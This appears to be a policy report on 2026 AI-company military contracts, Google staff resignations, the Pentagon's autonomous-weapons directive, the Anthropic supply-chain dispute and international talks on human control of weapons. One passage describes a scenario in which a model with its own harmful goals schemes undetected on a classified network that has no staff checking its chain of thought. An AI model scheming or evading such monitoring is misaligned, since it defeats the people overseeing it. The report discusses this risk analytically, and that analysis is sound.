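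Altman partly conceded that complaint, saying the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and tried to amend it (Chatham House, *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance*, 2026).

A later dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out what a company has agreed to. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause.

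### Google's classified deal

Google signed its own agreement in late April 2026, allowing classified use of its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) quotes terms stating that the technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight.

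Those phrases express a wish, and experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to follow them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. OpenAI's contract seemed to lack that requirement, though OpenAI had published only part of the text. Google also gave up any "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

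About 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse. They warned that the military could use Google's AI "in inhumane or extremely harmful ways" and argued that staying out of classified work was the only reliable way to prevent misuse. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied in a memo to staff. According to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, he agreed that current AI tools were not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. But he did not describe the safeguards in the contract or explain how anyone would check compliance on a classified network, so he did not answer the letter's main argument, that Google would have no way to know whether the safeguards were being followed.

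The same DeepMind researcher cautioned against exaggerating the immediate danger, because models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. The researcher worried more that a company that had handed over today's models with few limits would find it hard to impose stricter terms on more capable ones.

Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist at DeepMind, objected under his own name. He told Business Insider in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of Google's decision.

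### The resignations at Google in 2026

René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, wrote a farewell note to colleagues on 18 May. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that he called himself a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for armed forces that wage offensive wars. He said purely defensive action was "somewhat more nuanced".

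Mayrhofer put little trust in the word "lawful" because he believed the current US government had repeatedly violated international law. As an Austrian academic, he feared that the Pentagon would use Google's AI for mass surveillance of people in the European Union, including himself and his family. He also complained that Google had quietly dropped its climate goals and that its top managers now made such decisions without debate.

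He immediately stopped all work on AI systems the deal might cover and planned to serve out his notice until 31 August, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He did not blame colleagues who stayed, because he had a tenured university post while many of them depended on their salaries.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, left on 9 June. He had first campaigned for Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved when federal officers shot two people dead in January. He turned to the Pentagon contract as pressure on AI companies grew.

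Turner's central charge is that Google broke its promises. He lists them in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*:

- When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.
- In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" work on lethal autonomous weapons, from developing and making them to selling and using them. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed it as well.
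- Google's AI principles of the same year excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that dropped those exclusions.

Hassabis said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He has also argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that the company still asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. The 2018 principles contained a similar test, so Hassabis can claim some continuity. But they also contained prohibitions that applied whatever the benefits, and the new version has none, so Turner is right about the text.

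It is less clear whether the Pentagon deal breaks the 2018 pledge. Supplying a general-purpose model does not necessarily count as supporting autonomous weapons, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Gemini in one. Turner answers that Google gave up its power to prevent such a use and will probably never find out if it happens. He thinks the pledge's signatories should explain how the deal is consistent with it, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or resign. It is reasonable to ask them for an explanation even if the pledge does not strictly require them to resign.

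Turner also tried to negotiate. He recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight arrangements. The contract language was meant to prohibit autonomous targeting without human control but allow uses he considered trustworthy, such as missile defence.

That standard, applied to each engagement, would require much more than the wording Google accepted. Suppose an army sends 200 drones to attack 200 separate targets. If a human must control each engagement, someone has to approve each of the 200 attacks and can stop after the third if something looks wrong. Under "appropriate human oversight", one officer's approval of the whole operation might be enough. If the operation were a mass killing, requiring approval for each attack could give someone a chance to refuse that they would not otherwise have.

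Turner's proposal would have created a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could advise Pichai and the chief scientist but not overrule them. If they ignored its advice, all AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. This would have made a bad contract more embarrassing to sign, but it would have done little to help outsiders check what the military did afterwards.

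Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff. Junior employees gave it a first review, but Turner says the senior staff never got back to him, and a few weeks later he learned of the deal from a group chat. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he thinks Google could then have walked away.

Turner was also disappointed by people outside the company. He writes that Stuart Russell agreed, onstage at a conference in February, to push for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and promised to poll his organisation's members. Neither the statement nor the poll happened, though Russell did call the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage. His silence afterwards suggests that even prominent critics are an unreliable check on a particular contract, though it has no bearing on whether his arguments about autonomous weapons are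 correct.

Another DeepMind employee, Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She objected to both the Pentagon deal and Google's cloud contract with Israel. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, quotes her as saying she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Her statement comes closer than most from 2026 to a claim about the scale of killing. She was describing military AI in general, though, and would presumably also object to a system that only advised human commanders.

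### The case for staying or joining

Hassabis defends staying. He told his biographer that he first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust, but later focused on building trust and having a seat "at the table", where he could help decide safety questions as they arose.

Turner questions what that seat has produced, since the Pentagon deal contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. Kirsch, who was still at DeepMind when Turner published his essay, reached the same conclusion independently. But Google reportedly stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract after an internal ethics review, and Turner acknowledges that the review process is sometimes effective. It can stop a project that is obviously a weapon, but it can do little about a general-purpose model whose uses the customer keeps secret.

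Other technologists have chosen defence work because they think it is right. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, argued in his October 2024 essay "The Defense Reformation" that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency" and that the technology industry and the armed forces needed to reunite. If a war with China is a real possibility, engineers who refuse to help may leave their own side weaker without making anyone safer.

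Palmer Luckey, who designed the Oculus virtual-reality headset and later co-founded the drone maker Anduril, makes a more direct case for autonomy. He has argued that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. This is a good argument against treating all autonomy as evil, because a mine that could recognise a bus would be an improvement. But it doesn't apply to drones that search for victims, because a mine stays where someone put it.

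Sankar and Luckey profit from the work they recommend, as Google's executives do from theirs. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but their arguments could still be right.

A practical argument for staying is that a resignation may change nothing. In May the War Department listed eight companies that had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX. If one company had dropped out, the Pentagon could have turned to the other seven. The staff who stayed after others resigned might also have been those least troubled by the work.

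However, the Maven protest was still affecting Google's relations with the Pentagon eight years later. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. Several Google researchers, including Dean, had also just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The officials' doubts did not prevent the deal.

Employees probably have less power than they did in 2018. Laura Nolan told Fortune that layoffs have weakened their position, and that Google responded to Maven by closing many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

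### What the objections were about

| Reason | Who gave it | Relevance to mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing | Nolan | Weapons could start a war or commit atrocities by accident |
| Unreliability | Nolan | Untested conditions, hacking or deception could cause such an accident |
| Missing human authorisation | Kalinowski, Turner | Nobody might be in a position to refuse or halt an attack |
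| Broken promises | Mayrhofer, Turner | Company pledges may fail when they are most needed |
| Weak contracts | Turner, signatories of the 2026 letter | A supplier may be unable to detect or prevent misuse |

Few of the 2026 statements predict mass killing. Kalinowski wanted more deliberation, Mayrhofer refused on principle to help an army wage offensive war, and Turner wrote mainly about pledges and contracts. None of the three described a scenario in which autonomous weapons kill hundreds of people.

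Turner does raise the possibility of a much larger catastrophe, in which a model that had developed harmful goals of its own schemes unnoticed on a classified network, with access to military decision-makers and infrastructure. AI developers look for signs of deception in a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering, but he expects that a classified network would by default have no staff trained to do this. The risk would exist even if every weapon on the network needed a human to fire it.

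### How much weight the testimony deserves

None of the people named here who resigned from Google or OpenAI appears to have built a weapon. They worked on cloud infrastructure, hardware, phone security, AI safety and electrical grids. They can be good witnesses to what their managers told them and how their company reached a decision, but most have no special knowledge of how often a drone misidentifies a truck.

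Nolan is a partial exception because her job was to stop complex systems from failing, so her opinion on the limits of testing deserves more weight than a layperson's. Her expertise is much less useful for predicting how generals would deploy a weapon or how a government would react to an accident.

Giving up a well-paid job is evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can be wrong. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. The sacrifice varied, however, and Mayrhofer said his university post made leaving easier.

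The public also hears mostly from those who object. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were nearly 5% of the workforce. By early 2026 it had about 190,000, so even a thousand signatures would be only about 0.5%. The other employees did not necessarily approve. According to the DeepMind researcher, many employees did not know about the 2026 deal because Google never clearly told them.

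The objectors' strongest claims don't require taking their word for them. Anyone can compare Google's 2018 principles with those from 2025. Lawyers with no stake in Google have read the reported contract terms and found them as weak as Turner says. Nolan's argument about software states can be judged on its merits. By contrast, Turner is guessing when he says that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. Dean had left Google by early August, but he did not publicly link his departure to the Pentagon.

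The companies' assurances need the same scrutiny. Walker and Altman know more than the public about what their companies signed, but they may not know what the military does with a model once it runs on a classified network. People who build, test or operate weapons would know much more, though secrecy rules keep most of them quiet. The Ukrainian engineer who described drones choosing their own victims is a more useful witness to how such weapons behave than anyone who has left Google.

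## The United States position on human judgment over force

OpenAI's and Google's contracts leave most decisions about autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's rules matter more than the companies' promises. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023.

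The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop". The Washington think tank CSIS made the same point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

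The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that people can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander could exercise judgment before every shot, or only once, when deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target.

### How a weapon gets approved

Suppose the US Navy wants a drone that can search a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any missile boat it recognises, with nobody supervising it. Its developers would first check whether the drone needs approval from senior officials. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

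- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against very fast or very numerous attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only weapons that target equipment ("materiel"), so a supervised gun that fired at people approaching a base would need senior approval.

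The sea drone fits none of the exemptions, so three officials must approve it before formal development, which begins once a preliminary design exists. Three officials must approve it again before the Navy puts it into operational use.

| | Before development | Before operational use |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
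| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Tests and training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | The design keeps failures and their consequences to a minimum | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone monitors it for new problems |
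| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the drone will work against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also show that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator before it continues. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop when its two hours ran out. This would prevent a runaway weapon from searching for targets for days, but it would not necessarily prevent a drone with faulty recognition software from attacking one fishing boat after another during those two hours.

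The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and gives no figure for what is acceptable. This is a sensible way to treat any weapon, since firing one always carries some risk.

Fleet size gets little attention in the procedure. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Increasing an order from 100 drones to 10,000 isn't on that list, although it would multiply the deaths that one shared fault could cause. Reviewers could still raise the issue when they consider the consequences of failure.

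Software updates are a more immediate problem. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain that armed forces want to retrain recognition software on recent battlefield data. Even small changes to the training data can alter the software's behaviour, and testing one version may take longer than developing the next. Officials have to decide whether each update is substantial enough to need another senior review. If they require too many reviews, troops may fight with outdated software, and if they require too few, a bad update could reach every drone in a fleet.

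Wood and Hamilton suggest placing military lawyers and operators inside defence companies as advisers, rather than curtailing the reviews. Reviewers would then have evidence from the start and could find a fault before engineers had built several versions on top of it. This could save time without lowering the standard. But companies would decide whether to seek the advice, and advisers who had helped to shape a weapon might hesitate to criticise it later.

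The directive lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but it doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The weapon would still have to be tested and designed for human judgment, but senior officials would no longer have to verify this. Congress has since legislated on these waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the title of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* as "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". Members of Congress should therefore learn of a waiver, though the public may not.

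The whole review procedure addresses accidents, as did the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The procedure would offer little protection against a massacre ordered from the top, because every official who reviews a weapon or can waive the review serves under the defence secretary.

### Why the Pentagon wants a flexible standard

American diplomats said in 2016 that the right amount of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. According to Just Security, officials have to consider the weapon's function, how it could fail, its surroundings and the time available. A rule that suited an officer with hours to plan a bombing would make missile defences useless. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that officials wrote the directive to be adaptable to new technology.

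This is a good argument against a single rule for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't set different rules for different uses, such as one for missile defence and another for attacks in cities. Without such rules, an official can approve almost any arrangement and call it appropriate, and outsiders have no way to show that it isn't.

Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urges the department to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process and not to focus too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This definition would suit the sea drone, whose commander makes the important choices before launch. But it would be a poor substitute for the power to stop a weapon, because a commander who chose the area carefully may still need to call off the attack if a ferry enters it.

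People also read the 2023 revision differently. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the revision seemed designed to bring such weapons into the arsenal. Both readings can be right, because a developer who knows which forms to complete and whom to ask is more likely to finish the process.

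### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

There seems to be no confirmed public example of a weapon that was approved or turned down in the Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system" (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer.

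The directive allows offensive fully autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them. According to Just Security, a natural reading is that the US military does not currently authorise any, but the text can't establish this because officials could have approved some in secret. Just Security identifies Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as a possible candidate.

The Pentagon has reason not to tell its enemies which weapons can choose their own targets, but it could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected or exempted by waiver without naming them. Those figures would show whether the review process ever blocks a weapon.

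### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon ordered its "any lawful use" policy for AI suppliers on 9 January 2026. The order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Anthropic was already working with the military. ARI cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model in Operation Absolute Resolve (the January raid in Venezuela) and in the war with Iran, through the targeting software Maven Smart System. The company was reportedly willing to adapt its terms further, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

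Anthropic argued that current AI systems are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so he left open the possibility of supplying them later. His argument would no longer hold if tests showed that the models worked well in combat, including against an enemy trying to fool them. The objection also didn't rule out using Claude to help officers choose targets.

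The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Its strongest argument is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Officials could also have pointed to Directive 3000.09, under which an unreliable model ought to fail testing and never reach a battlefield. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the military was using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in an autonomous weapon.

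Anthropic had reason to doubt that the directive was enough. The Pentagon can rewrite it, waive its reviews and keep their results secret. Emil Michael, who argued the Pentagon's side in the dispute, is also under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. A contract that ruled out the use would have given Anthropic a safeguard that did not depend on his judgment.

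After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies. The label is meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's actions in February and March unprecedented. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the government had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full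 appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The judges were deciding how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a supplier, not whether Claude could safely choose targets. Their rulings affect whether other companies will dare to refuse terms they consider dangerous. A company that sees Anthropic lose government business may accept such terms, even if it might eventually win in court.

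### The June memorandum and the missing directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 text as current on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy could be secret.

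The administration's memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and make them controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by recalling its drones after they hit the wrong convoy. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It mentions human oversight only where it criticizes America's competitors for disregarding it. It does hold commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI.

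It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect these provisions to Anthropic. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, calls the central demand "no 'kill switches'".

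A supplier might use its kill switch in the middle of a battle, or an intruder might take control of it. But the switch could also let someone outside the chain of command stop a massacre. The memorandum rules out that safeguard and leaves commanders to prevent misuse.

Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. He thinks an update made sense and could make the directive easier for the public to understand, though he questions whether people will trust this administration to carry out a responsible policy. He told NOTUS he was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that won't hit their own side, but that doesn't guarantee the military will insist on them. It fielded Patriot with an automatic mode that an Army psychologist had warned about years earlier.

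Changes to targeting doctrine could matter as much as the new directive, because the directive doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) says that Bloomberg examined internal documents and reported in June that revised American doctrine gives AI a more important role in choosing targets. The title means "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars", which is a stronger claim than the one attributed to Bloomberg. Life.ru is a Russian tabloid that receives state money, and its second-hand account is not reliable enough to establish whether a person must still approve each target.

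### What Congress has asked for

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He asked six questions about weapons and targeting software and requested answers by 26 June. The questions covered how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

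One of Gallego's questions concerned sabotage. An adversary might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then expel American forces. The directive is supposed to prevent such killings, but testers who look only for ordinary malfunctions would probably miss the ways an enemy could cause them deliberately. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back.

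A Pentagon official told NOTUS that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" and attributed this position to Directive 3000.09. The statement may accurately describe what American forces have done, but the directive does not require a human operator in the loop.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, completed on 10 June, would put more of the policy into law. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would maintain a database of failures and near misses, and the bill would prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

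These clauses would make the standard much firmer. Records of target selection would help investigators after an accident. Poor data left the cause of one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns in dispute. Reports of near misses could reveal a shared fault before it killed anyone. But the bill doesn't require approval for each attack, and a weapon that allows supervision may still operate where jamming makes supervision impossible. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve.

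The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Even a carefully worded standard from Congress would not make up for having more weapons and fewer testers.

The text closely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so it had support from both parties. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June. Horowitz would like Congress to require by law that humans have a role in decisions about force. A law would last longer than a directive, which the Pentagon can change on its own.

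### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in today's armed forces. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the headquarters is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. The Senate committee's bill would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

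Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

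Unmanned drones include those that people fly remotely, and the command could buy huge numbers of these. Any fully autonomous drones would still have to pass the senior reviews, because the directive covers every part of the department. Commanders also need approval to use or modify a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories.

Three senior officials can carefully review a few major weapons a year, but they would probably struggle to review dozens of cheap models whose software changes every few weeks. A commander responsible for speed would have good reason to ask for broader approvals or waivers. A single headquarters would also make it easier to standardise software across the services. That should make the drones cheaper and easier to test, but it would increase the number that could fail together.

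### Disagreement among soldiers

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, about 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks AI could have helped by combining the sensor reports and pointing out contradictions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But he opposes letting them decide whom to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to judge which, and he says AI does not make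 such judgments.

Ramos's own story is weak evidence for human judgment, since he and his men made the mistake despite having good equipment and several sources of information. It is better evidence that human control keeps someone responsible, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. If a machine had chosen the target, the officer who launched it might have said that he never picked that spot.

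His claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace people in this kind of fighting is also stronger than he needs. Nobody can be sure what future systems will be able to do. It would be enough to show that no current weapon can reliably tell fighters from civilians at close range, and that an army would learn of the weapon's errors only after people had died.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, is more optimistic. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that experienced operators who know the laws of war could use autonomous weapons to make force more ethical, if the weapons are designed responsibly and suitably controlled. He considers a ban or heavy regulation counterproductive. Their experience may explain part of the difference between him and Ramos, since an air force usually picks its targets from a distance and often has time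 to plan, while Ramos had to decide under fire.

Ramos's distinction helps identify where a machine is most likely to make a mistake, but it is less useful for identifying where a mistake would kill the most people. A rifle-armed robot that misjudges someone in a street may kill one person before a soldier intervenes. The sky is usually easier for a sensor to interpret, but a single mistake there can kill hundreds, as the *Vincennes* shootdown did. A rule that allowed autonomy in open air and sea would need to keep the weapons away from civilian flights and passenger ships, or keep a person in charge of every shot when such aircraft or ships were nearby.

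## Other governments and the negotiations on human control

The American standard lets officials decide how much human judgment each weapon needs. Campaigners wanted a test that people outside the government could apply too. In April 2013 the small British group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Diplomats took up the phrase when the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. The phrase let them discuss what people should do without first agreeing on which machines count as autonomous.

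### What meaningful human control involves

No treaty defines meaningful human control, but most versions share five elements. Suppose an officer wants to send 20 drones to destroy tanks on a mountain road. A typical version would require that:

- the officer knows what the drones can recognise, what they might mistake for a tank and who else uses the road
- the drones behave predictably enough for the officer to foresee what they will attack
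- they search only that road, and stop before the officer's information about it goes out of date
- someone can call them off in time to make a difference
- someone has to answer for the results.

An officer who doesn't know that the drones sometimes confuse buses with tanks has no reason to call them off when a bus appears. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made a similar point in Geneva in March. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) described users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key component of control.

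Armies can fairly object that they have never had this much control over some ordinary weapons. A crew that fires an unguided shell over a hill can't call it back and may know little about who is on the other side. But the shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, whereas who gets hit by a drone that searches for its own targets depends on who happens to come along.

The phrase "individual attacks" is also ambiguous, because a single decision could satisfy the standard if launching a thousand drones counts as one attack. In 2025 the chair of the CCW's expert group asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If indirect control counts, a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy may be under human control, but if it doesn't, every fully autonomous weapon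 is by definition outside human control.

Diplomats later moved away from the term "meaningful" human control. By November 2024 the group's draft referred instead to "context-appropriate" control and judgement, and prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. During the September 2026 talks, campaigners held a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

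### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off.

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed treaty-style wording for the second ban, which would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws mines that a person sets off but not mines that only a vehicle sets off. Similarly, the ICRC's ban would cover a drone that searches for human figures but not one that searches for tanks, even though tanks have people inside. The ban would also apply to any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person, which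 would presumably include a drone that homes in on somebody's phone.

The words "designed or used" mean the ban would also cover a drone that an army bought as an anti-tank weapon and then set to find and attack people.

The ICRC's other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. They could not attack bridges or power stations, even when an army could lawfully bomb the same structure with a piloted aircraft. The restriction would also give some protection to fighters who travel in ordinary pickup trucks, which is a disadvantage for an army that faces them.

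The ICRC also worries about the use of autonomous weapons in policing. Human rights law generally allows lethal force only as a last resort, and the ICRC doubts that weapons that target people could meet that test. Policing matters to the risk of mass killing because soldiers' refusals have protected people best when the government threatening them was their own. The CCW wouldn't address this concern by itself, since it applies to armed conflicts and not to riots or other internal unrest.

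### What each government's wording would forbid

In June 2023, Russell reviewed Britain's statements on autonomous weapons for a House of Lords inquiry, in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). In 2013 a minister said that the Ministry of Defence had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention. In 2021 British diplomats opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". These statements seem to renounce autonomous weapons, and Russell asked why Britain would also oppose a treaty against weapons it said it would never use.

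Russell pointed to the British definition, which reserved "autonomous" for machines "capable of accepting higher-level intent". A weapon that followed identifiable rules was only "automated". This category would include a Harpy, or a drone programmed to attack every adult man it detected. Russell concluded that Britain was giving up nothing "except for weapons that may never exist". He added that if autonomous weapons could decide a war, it would be "military suicide" to renounce them while insisting that enemies remain free to use them.

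Russell called Britain a good-faith participant in the talks, and British officials may oppose a treaty because they believe existing law already forbids the weapons they object to. But the definition made their promise sound much stronger than it was. The 2021 wording is broader, but design, testing and launch are all parts of a weapon's life, so a commander could satisfy "throughout their lifecycle" without approving any particular target.

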